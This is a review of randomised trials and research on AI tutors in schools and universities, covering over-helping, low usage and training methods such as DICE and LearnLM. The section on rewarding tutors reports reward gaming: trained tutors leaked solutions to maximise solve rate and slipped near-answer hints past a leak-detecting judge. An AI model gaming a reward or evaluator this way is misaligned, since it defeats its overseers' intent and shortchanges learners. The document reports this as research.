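Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 SD more per school year than those of the comparison students (p < 0.10). The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. The difference between the years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

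Those averages include students who had left the remedial block because their scores improved. For students who attended it for the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, treats this as the main result. But the estimate is for the whole programme, and students spent most of that time doing exercises without talking to the tutor.

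The gain is about what we would expect from the exercises alone. Students logged an average of 10.8 hours on Khan Academy in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of the same platform without an AI tutor, which estimated gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the trial found 0.08. The comparison is rough, because the trial was randomised and the other study relied on natural variation between classrooms, but it suggests that Khanmigo added little.

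Khanmigo's logs point the same way. For 563 students in the second year, the researchers matched every message to the exercise the student was doing. Students made a mistake in 56,362 exercise sessions and messaged Khanmigo in 9,362 of them, or 17%. Here is what they sent in all their maths sessions:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
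| A click on a ready-made prompt, such as one asking for help with the problem | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers in the first row may mean that students were making little effort, but a tutor that asks one small question after another also encourages short answers.

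Too little use of Khanmigo seems to best explain this trial's results. Too much help is an unlikely explanation, since students got no help from Khanmigo in most of the sessions where they made mistakes. Among students with access, those who mastered more skills each week gained more, but the number of chats did not predict gains once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Students chose how much to chat, so this doesn't prove that the chats were useless.

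It is less clear why students didn't use it. Having to click to open the chat doesn't seem to have mattered much. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically soon after the page loaded, and the researchers detected no change in how often students sent messages. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student can already use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

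Khanmigo's refusal to give answers may also have put some students off. In one exchange, paraphrased by the researchers, a student told it to just give the answer, saying there was no point redoing a question they had already got wrong. No group in the trial had a tutor that gave more help, so the trial can't show whether that would have increased use or learning.

Like Khanmigo, an AI reading tutor got little use in two randomised trials with about 350 elementary school pupils, described in Stanford SCALE's *Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them*. Pupils were supposed to log on for two 30-minute sessions a week but, according to LA School Report, averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Raising use may not be enough to improve learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which human tutors got pupils to use a literacy platform more,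 but their achievement didn't improve.

### Eedi's British trials

The maths platform Eedi avoids part of this problem by opening a chat whenever a student gets a question wrong. In its first British trial, pupils who chatted with a supervised AI tutor did better on the next topic than pupils who read a hint. That trial measured learning only within the platform and soon after the help. A second, larger trial with Google DeepMind ran from April to July 2026 and added a standardised test before and after.

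The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports the results for 1,179 students in 10 schools. They spent about 30 to 35 minutes of class time a week on Eedi, with a teacher in the room. Eedi randomly assigned each student to one kind of help after mistakes and kept it the same throughout:

- practice questions and pre-recorded videos, the platform's standard help
- a text chat with an expert human tutor
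- a chat with an AI tutor, with a person approving its messages
- the same AI tutor with a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits.

According to Eedi's *Launched*, the AI tutor already had the question and the misconception the student probably held. This may be why the extra summary made little difference.

After any kind of tutoring, students answered 56–58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after the standard help. But after ten weeks, tutoring had not improved scores on Star Maths, a standardised test. Among the 916 students who took it both times, those with an AI tutor did about as well as those without tutoring, and those with a human tutor did slightly worse.

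Part of the explanation is likely that tutoring displaced other practice. The 74 says that the tutored students probably covered less material in more depth, which would help them with the topics they discussed but leave them with less practice on others. On a broad test, the two effects would then cancel out.

The trial was also too small and short to rule out a modest benefit. The ten weekly sessions totaled five or six hours. At the gain per hour seen in Tennessee, that much practice would raise scores by about 0.04 SD. Even if tutoring had doubled the gain from every hour, the groups would have differed by only about 0.04 SD, which is hard to detect with roughly 230 students in each.

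It's also possible that the AI tutor gave too much help, since leading a student to the right answer could raise scores on the next similar question without much effect weeks later. But students with human tutors did no better on Star Maths than students with the AI, so any such problem wasn't specific to the LLM.

Both kinds of tutoring also appeared to help girls and may have set boys back. Because the overall effect was near zero, a gain in one group has to be balanced by a loss in another, and splits like this often arise by chance. The finding needs to be tested in new data before anyone acts on it.

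The 74 reports that Eedi began another trial in September 2026, with more than 15,000 students, in which the AI talks to students directly and people step in only when a conversation goes wrong. Eedi has also announced a partnership with the curriculum company Imagine Learning for a trial in the United States. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a further British trial, for low-income students, that is large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. It may still be too small, because the whole Khan Academy programme in Tennessee produced less than half that effect in a year.

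### The Maryland trial

One university trial found a large loss in student performance. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. (Jing Liu, who led the trial, is not the Liu who led the fractions experiments.) The researchers sorted 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors would get the university's "virtual study assistant", a GPT-4o chatbot that draws on materials the instructor has picked. It answers questions directly unless the instructor switches it to a tutoring mode.

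Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the chatbot, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower (p < 0.10). Homework scores didn't improve. Students with access were active on the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation there, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students.

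About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work, so at first it seems like a plain chatbot doing students' thinking for them. The October 2026 version of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* suggests that the tutor displaced other learning activities. Students who used it were also more likely than classmates who didn't to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

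Few students used the chatbot. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper under criticism as saying that about 15% of the students with access opened the chatbot at least once, and that about 40% of those used it for only one session. In most courses, students barely used it. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the reported effects are implausible on their face and that many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong.

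Simple arithmetic supports him. If access affected only the students who used the chatbot, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 / 0.15) and their participation by 6 SD. Drops that large aren't believable for a tool that many of them opened once, so neither over-scaffolding nor displacement by this chatbot can be the main cause.

Access to the official chatbot might have affected students who never opened it. Liu and colleagues say readers should consider the wider AI environment. For example, an instructor who links to an official chatbot may seem to approve of AI in general, which leads students to use ChatGPT instead. Researchers couldn't detect this from the trial's chat logs.

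Chance differences between instructors could also explain the gap. Instructors typically decide how hard to grade and how many quizzes and discussions to put on the course site, and only 15 of them had the chatbot. A few strict graders, or a few who ran most of their course on paper, could produce a sizeable gap even with random assignment. Comparing sections of the same course controls for subject matter but not for differences between instructors.

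The implementation was weak. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in the mode that guides students towards an answer, and Liu and colleagues say their findings don't establish what a more scaffolded tutor would do. But weak implementation should produce no effect rather than a large fall in grades, so the fall remains unexplained.

In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, a tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD without displacing reading, which is a reason to doubt that AI tutors generally crowd out other study. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who first had to read on their own. However, participants were preparing for a paid test in one 25-minute session, and students in a term-long course have many more activities to drop.

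### When teachers decide how students use the tutor

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a second study that Liu released the same month, partly to show that the evidence on AI in education isn't all bad. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor that can chat, draw on a shared whiteboard and speak aloud in several languages through a cartoon of the student's own teacher. Teachers chose the problems and decided which students would do them.

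Students who solved at least two problems a week with the AI tutor Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who solved fewer or none. This doesn't show that Goblins raised scores, because the study was not an experiment and students who practise more may simply be more motivated. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is a low bar, and only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

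Arizona and Maryland therefore differed mostly in who started the work. In Arizona, a teacher assigned problems that came with the tutor, while in Maryland, students had to think of a reason to open the chatbot.

Two randomised trials also found gains when teachers led the use of AI or designed it. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 SD, more than a year of typical progress, with the largest gains among stronger students. Because teachers led its use, this result is weak evidence of what students would gain from using Gemini on their own. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better learning in a trial with 7,200 enrolments over three terms. The trial assigned 29 new classes to AI and 21 to a control group. Unlike the Maryland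 instructors, who mostly left the chatbot on its default setting, these instructors designed the AI support themselves.

Eedi has found something similar with its homework platform, which doesn't use the AI tutor. Eedi's *Five things I learned* compares a successful trial with one whose smaller effect could have been chance. In the successful trial, teachers used the results in class, for instance by starting the next lesson with the question most students had got wrong. In the other, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom. Classroom use is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it is convenient for a company selling the product, and Eedi proposed it after the results were in.

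AI tutors may help students even without a teacher. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* found that students revising for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16, scored 0.33 SD higher with an AI platform called Medly than with their usual revision. However, 31% of students dropped out of the 2026 trial before the final test, including 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group. The true effect is smaller than 0.33 SD if the control group lost its stronger students, and larger if it lost its weaker ones.

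### Which trials recorded how much help students got?

Few of these trials provide much evidence about whether tutors gave too much help, because they recorded how often students used the tutor in more detail than how much of the work it did for them. Oreopoulos and Low classified the students' messages but not Khanmigo's replies. They know that Khanmigo was instructed to withhold answers, but not how many of its hints left students only a trivial step. The Maryland researchers sorted the students' requests and knew which mode each instructor had chosen, which shows what kind of help students wanted but only roughly what they got. The Arizona result is based on the number of problems solved.

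Eedi is in the best position to measure the help the AI gave, because it recorded how the supervising tutors edited the AI's messages in its first trial and published an analysis of the conversations with its second. A useful next step would be to score each reply for how much of the solution it revealed and compare those scores with students' later results on the same topic, though this would show only a correlation.

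A cleaner test would randomly vary the help students get. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes such a trial, planned for English schools in 2027. Students aged 14 and 15 will revise science with a guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI, then take an unaided test one to two weeks later. The researchers are seeking up to 63 schools. If the guided and standard groups score the same, they will need the chat logs to tell whether the guidance made no difference or students ignored it.

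## Can a tutor be prompted or trained to give the right amount of help?

Developers can get a chatbot to help less by telling it to, but only up to a point. In TutorMoments, a prompt describing good tutoring made every model over-scaffold less, but GPT 5.5 still did so in a third of moments. The Turkish experiment's GPT Tutor also needed teacher-written hints for every problem, which would be a lot of work for a whole curriculum.

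Students also try to get round a tutor's instructions. *LearnLM* (2024) reports that when Google asked schools and education companies what they wanted from a model, they most often asked for one that follows a teacher's instructions, such as not giving away the answer, even when a student pushes back. Researchers have therefore tried to change the models, or to add software that decides when the model steps in.

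### Why models help too much

One proposed cause is training that rewards direct answers. The LearnLM team describes today's systems as "tuned to present information by default".

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor a simulated student in maths, and rewarded it only when the student could solve the problem afterwards. The share of test conversations in which the model gave away the solution rose from 29% before training to 90% after, because that was the easiest way to get the student to the right answer. Companies don't train chatbots in quite this way, but users who rate replies by whether the homework got done create a similar incentive.

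Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, propose another cause. The people or models who write example replies for a tutor to imitate usually have the solution in front of them. They can see at once when a student is going wrong, so stepping in always looks justified. A tutor trained on these examples learns to step in but lacks the knowledge that justified it. The example conversations also have a teacher's message after every student message, so they never show a teacher leaving a student alone.

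The evidence for this second cause is weaker. Pal and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the interventions in their tutoring data did not help or did harm. Interventions from teacher-led dialogues also helped less than interventions on single steps of a problem. But GPT-5 labelled both sets with the solution in its prompt, so knowing the answer can't by itself explain the difference.

### Rewarding a model for teaching

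Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then added a penalty for bad teaching. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Each training conversation went as follows:

1. The tutor and the simulated student discussed a problem for up to 16 turns.
2. The student then tried the problem several times, and the share of correct answers became the solve score.
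3. A language model judged the conversation twice for leaking the answer and twice for helpfulness. If any of these verdicts was negative, the tutor lost a penalty, λ.

Reward = solve score − λ × (1 if any verdict was negative, otherwise 0)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that one tutor gives away the solution, and the student then gets it right in six of eight tries. Another tutor only hints, and the student gets it right in three of eight. Without a penalty for giving away the solution, the first tutor earns the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.375. With λ = 0.75, the first tutor's reward falls to 0, so the second tutor earns the higher reward.

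The table shows how tutors did on 500 new problems. A different language model judged whether they had leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
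| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With λ = 1.5, the trained tutor leaked far less than before training and helped the student more. LearnLM hardly ever leaked, but the student it tutored barely improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may hold back too much when a student needs direct guidance.

λ effectively reduces the assistance dilemma to a single number, but the experiment can't show which value is best for people. The simulated student answered the same problem it had been tutored on, with the conversation still available, so the solve rate is more like a practice score than a posttest score. The researchers had not tested the tutors with real students, and they say a delayed test of transfer would be a better measure.

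Training also depends on what the judge counts as giving away the answer. Tutors with a low penalty often used shortcuts, such as asking "2+3=?", which nearly gives the answer. A judge that looked only for stated solutions would miss such hints, so training could produce a tutor that never states the answer but still does nearly all the thinking for the student.

Scoring one reply at a time creates a similar problem. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) had one model predict how likely the student was to answer correctly after each possible reply, and had GPT-4o grade the replies against a teaching rubric. They then trained a small model to prefer the replies with the best scores. If replies were ranked only by the prediction, "So what is 7 − 2?" would rank above almost any question that made the student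 think, so the rubric has to keep such easy questions from getting the best scores.

### DICE: choosing an action before writing a reply

Most LLM tutors respond to every student message with more teaching. DICE first decides whether and how to intervene by choosing one of six actions: accept the answer and move on, repair an arithmetic slip, give a conceptual hint, answer the student's question, ask for a justification, or steer the student back to the current step. A language model then writes the reply. Accepting counts as not intervening, although the tutor still sends a short acknowledgement.

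Training has three stages. First, a model learns to predict the best action from about 20,000 tutoring moments that GPT-5 has labelled. Next, Pal and colleagues check whether each labelled intervention was worth making, using a measure called Intervention Value:

IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, accept)

Here x is the situation, a is the action, and μ is the student's expected progress after that action. The researchers simulate the student's next response several times, and a judge model scores each response 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. The average score is the estimate of μ.

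Suppose a student has turned 3(x + 2) = 21 into 3x + 6 = 21, and the label is "give a hint". Four simulated responses after the hint score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.5. Four responses after a plain acknowledgement score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.625. The Intervention Value is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, so the hint did slightly worse than letting the student carry on. With only four responses of each kind, this is weak evidence. If one response after the hint had scored half a point more, the value would have been zero.

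In the last stage, the model trains on the labels again, but this time they don't all count equally. Every "accept" label has a weight w of 1. An intervention's weight is its Intervention Value, or 0 if the value is negative, so the model ignores the hint in the example. The model minimises this loss:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ w × log π(a | x) + β × (1/N) Σ D(π ‖ π₁)

N is the number of labelled moments, and π(a | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the labelled action. The first part of the loss falls when the model assigns high probabilities to labels with large weights. The second part keeps noisy simulations from moving the new model π too far from the first-stage model π₁. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β, which is 0.05 in the experiments, sets the strength of this penalty.

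These weights favour leaving students alone, regardless of the simulation results. An "accept" label always gets full weight, but an intervention would get full weight only if it took the student from no progress to full progress.

When DICE tutors, it also subtracts a penalty, c, from the log-probability, log π(a | x), of every action except accepting, then picks the action with the highest score. With c = 0.25, the best intervention has to be at least e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 times as likely as accepting. If the model gives arithmetic repair a probability of 0.45 and accepting 0.40, the ratio is only 1.125, so the tutor accepts, whereas without the penalty it would have stepped in.

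### What DICE achieved

Pal and colleagues tested DICE in sessions where a simulated student worked on an easy, a medium and a hard version of the same problem within 20 turns. The same small language model generated the replies for every tutor in this table except SocraticLM, an earlier model trained on Socratic dialogues.

| Tutor | Over-intervention rate | Sessions with all three problems solved | Average turns | Rate of accepting wrong final answers |
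|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to be Socratic | 0.880 | 21.6% | 18.0 | 0.076 |
| SocraticLM | 0.420 | 37.6% | 14.9 | 0.400 |
| DICE, with the cost | 0.028 | 56.4% | 11.9 | 0 |

With DICE, the over-intervention rate fell from 0.880 to 0.028, and the student solved all three problems more than twice as often as with the Socratic prompt. Choosing actions first accounted for nearly all of the change. Without the penalty, DICE still had an over-intervention rate of 0.036, and the student solved all three problems in 53.2% of sessions.

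A tutor that steps in less can let more mistakes through. DICE avoids this with a checker that compares the student's response with the correct answer before the tutor accepts it. Without the checker, its rate of accepting wrong final answers rose from 0 to 0.291, almost four times the rate of the Socratic prompt.

"Over-intervention" here means stepping in when the student is already right. This is narrower than over-scaffolding, because a tutor could avoid it completely and still give every struggling student the full solution. The measure also counts asking a correct student for a justification as a fault, while TutorMoments rewards this as pushing for rigour. It is also unclear whether the rates are shares of turns or of sessions, because the formula counts turns but Pal and colleagues describe another tutor's rate of 0.904 as a share of sessions.

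DICE, too, judges the student from more than her words, because the model that picks the action also gets the reference solution. A chatbot that a student opens for one homework question has to work out the solution itself. Current models can do that for most school maths, but it's less clear that they could for an essay.

Pal and colleagues say that their results come from simulated students and are not direct evidence of human learning. They used simulations because Intervention Value compares the same student at the same moment with and without the hint. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for a real student, though they could randomly assign hints to many students in similar situations.

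### Teaching a model to follow a teacher's instructions

The LearnLM team trained their model to follow whatever teaching instructions it got, instead of defining good tutoring themselves. They thought teachers and developers should specify suitable behaviour because it varies so much with age, subject and culture.

Each training conversation began with an instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Vague instructions were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them. Raters then labelled replies by how well they followed the instruction, and reinforcement learning on these ratings worked much better than training on examples alone. The team combined all this with the normal training of Google's Gemini model so that it could tutor when told to without losing its other abilities.

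In an evaluation of LearnLM, educators played learners in 49 scenarios, and other educators compared the transcripts. The second group preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31% on the study's preference scale, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built on, by 13%. The last comparison is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the training.

The educators who had played the learners had no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they preferred LearnLM to another model, 34% of their explanations mentioned giving away answers, compared with 19% when they preferred the other model. But one educator complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers". Training a model to teach doesn't necessarily make it brief, as LearnLM averaged 174 words a turn and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 130.

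In a later comparison by the same team, *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), one educator wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers". Google ran both evaluations of its own models. The LearnLM team acknowledges that it's unclear how well such ratings predict learning.

### Hints that stop short of the answer

A more modest approach is to have a model write several hints that get more specific but never state the answer. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) compared 18 open models on this task and tried the best one with 41 adults, most of whom had graduate degrees. One participant, asked to name the kingdom that includes *Candida* and *Trichophyton*, first guessed worms, then bacteria. A hint that linked the organisms to athlete's foot and thrush led the participant to the right answer, fungus.

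Each person answered 30 short science questions, ten of them without hints. For another ten, the model had written four hints in advance. For the other ten, it wrote each hint on request, taking the person's wrong answers into account. People averaged 6.4 correct answers out of ten without hints, 7.6 with the prepared hints and 7.9 with the adaptive ones. The questions without hints always came first, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the quiz. These are practice scores, and nobody took a test without hints afterwards.

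Participants said that 15% of the prepared hints and 18% of the adaptive ones gave away the answer. The study's formal definition of a hint allows hints that nearly give away the answer, such as "The name starts with the letter A", because it requires only that the person isn't certain to answer correctly afterwards. Some participants liked such hints, and others said that they taught nothing about the topic.

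Automatic checks missed most of the leaks that people noticed. A check for matching words found 7.5% of them, and a language model found 18%. For a question about which atom the Bohr model works for, the hint "It is the first element on the periodic table" doesn't contain the word "hydrogen", but participants felt it gave away the answer. This is a reason for caution about the leak rates in the reinforcement-learning experiment, which also came from a language model, though one with different instructions that judged maths conversations.

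Jangra and Muresan conclude that withholding solutions isn't enough, because people may still choose the hints that take the least thought.

### Which methods have raised people's scores?

Most of these methods have changed how a tutor behaves, but few have been put to the test of people's unaided work.

| Method | Effect on the tutoring | Effect on people's unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to hold back | Much less over-scaffolding in TutorMoments | GPT Tutor avoided the plain chatbot's harm but did no better than a textbook |
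| Rewards for teaching | Fewer leaked solutions | Not tested |
| DICE | Far fewer interruptions when the student is right | Not tested |
| LearnLM's training | Educators preferred its transcripts | Gains in two school trials, neither of which included the same model without the training |
| Chains of hints | More correct answers while people had the hints | Not tested |
| Choosing the next problem | Better student questions | Exam scores 0.15 SD higher |
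| Stepping in only after errors | Built into the software | 0.24 SD higher on practised problem types, with weak evidence |
| Fading steps as the student improves | Built into older software | More learning than with a fixed schedule |

In the British LearnLM trial, human tutors supervised the model. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that those tutors found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages the model drafted. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini, whose tutoring mode is called Guided Learning.

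The other trial tested Guided Learning in 12 schools in Sierra Leone (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that 1,763 students in 48 classrooms took part, and that the researchers asked teachers to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly maths lessons. The gain of 0.26 SD was well above that of Khan Academy's programme in Tennessee. But an ordinary chatbot might have done as well in the same teacher-led lessons, so the trial can't show that training the model to teach caused the gain.

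### Choosing the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied students' practice problems instead of the chatbot. Volunteers from ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python course in 2025, all with the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was told not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of the next problem from four levels.

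The algorithm has to estimate how much the student knows. Older software did this mainly from right and wrong answers, but that doesn't work well for programming, where almost everyone's first attempt fails, often because of a typo. Chung and colleagues instead used language models to count a student's serious attempts and rate her conversations with the chatbot. Asking what a variable represents earned a better rating than asking for the answer. The algorithm used these signals to estimate her starting level, how fast she was learning and how far she could get. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, gave her the first problem in the best sequence, and updated its estimates after she solved it.

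Students took the final exam in person, on paper and without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 SD higher (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). Chung and colleagues equate the average gain to six to nine months of schooling, because students in strong school systems gain about 0.2 to 0.3 SD a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

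Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent about three minutes longer on each one, according to The Hechinger Report. In the researchers' analysis, the extra time accounts for nearly the whole gain. Students chose how long to work, so this doesn't prove that the extra time caused the gain. But a fixed sequence that kept students working just as long might have raised scores as much.

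In the trial, students with personalised sequences also had better conversations with the chatbot, although it was the same one the other students used. A student with a problem at the right level may have less reason to ask for the answer. If so, a developer could reduce over-helping without changing the tutor's replies.

The volunteers were unusually motivated, partly because the course certificate could strengthen their college applications. Students who hurry through homework might respond differently. Since both groups had a chatbot that held back answers, the trial can't show whether holding back helped.

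### Would simpler rules work as well?

The Carnegie Mellon tutor spoke only after a wrong answer, so its over-intervention rate on finished answers was zero by DICE's definition, without any training. Asher and colleagues argue that a tutor should detect when a student is struggling and help until she succeeds. For problems with a checkable answer, their rule takes fewer resources than a trained policy and has been tested on people. Training a policy is more likely to be worthwhile when no program can check the work, such as an argument in an essay or a half-finished proof.

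Another rule is that students must try before they get help. When a student asked the Taipei chatbot for the answer, she had to say what she had tried before getting help. Such rules can backfire when the material is new. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students who had to start by reading alone learned less.

A developer can also limit the number of hints, but then has to decide what happens when a student runs out. In Jangra and Muresan's quiz, people who asked for hints used all four on about a third of the questions. The Carnegie Mellon tutor explained the answer after six replies. Neither study compared different limits, so neither shows which limit is best.

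Fading has better evidence, though it comes from older tutoring software that adjusted worked examples to each student's progress. None of the trained LLM tutors learns to reduce its help as a student improves. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward the tutor for one problem at a time, and DICE penalizes the tutor equally for stepping in on the first problem and on the third.

DICE's cost would be easy to adapt for fading. A tutor could start at c = 0.25 and raise it to 1 once the student had solved a few problems alone. It would then step in only if an intervention seemed at least 2.7 times as likely to be right as accepting her answer. Pal and colleagues didn't test this. A trial with real students would need to compare a rising cost with a fixed one, using a later test that students take without help.
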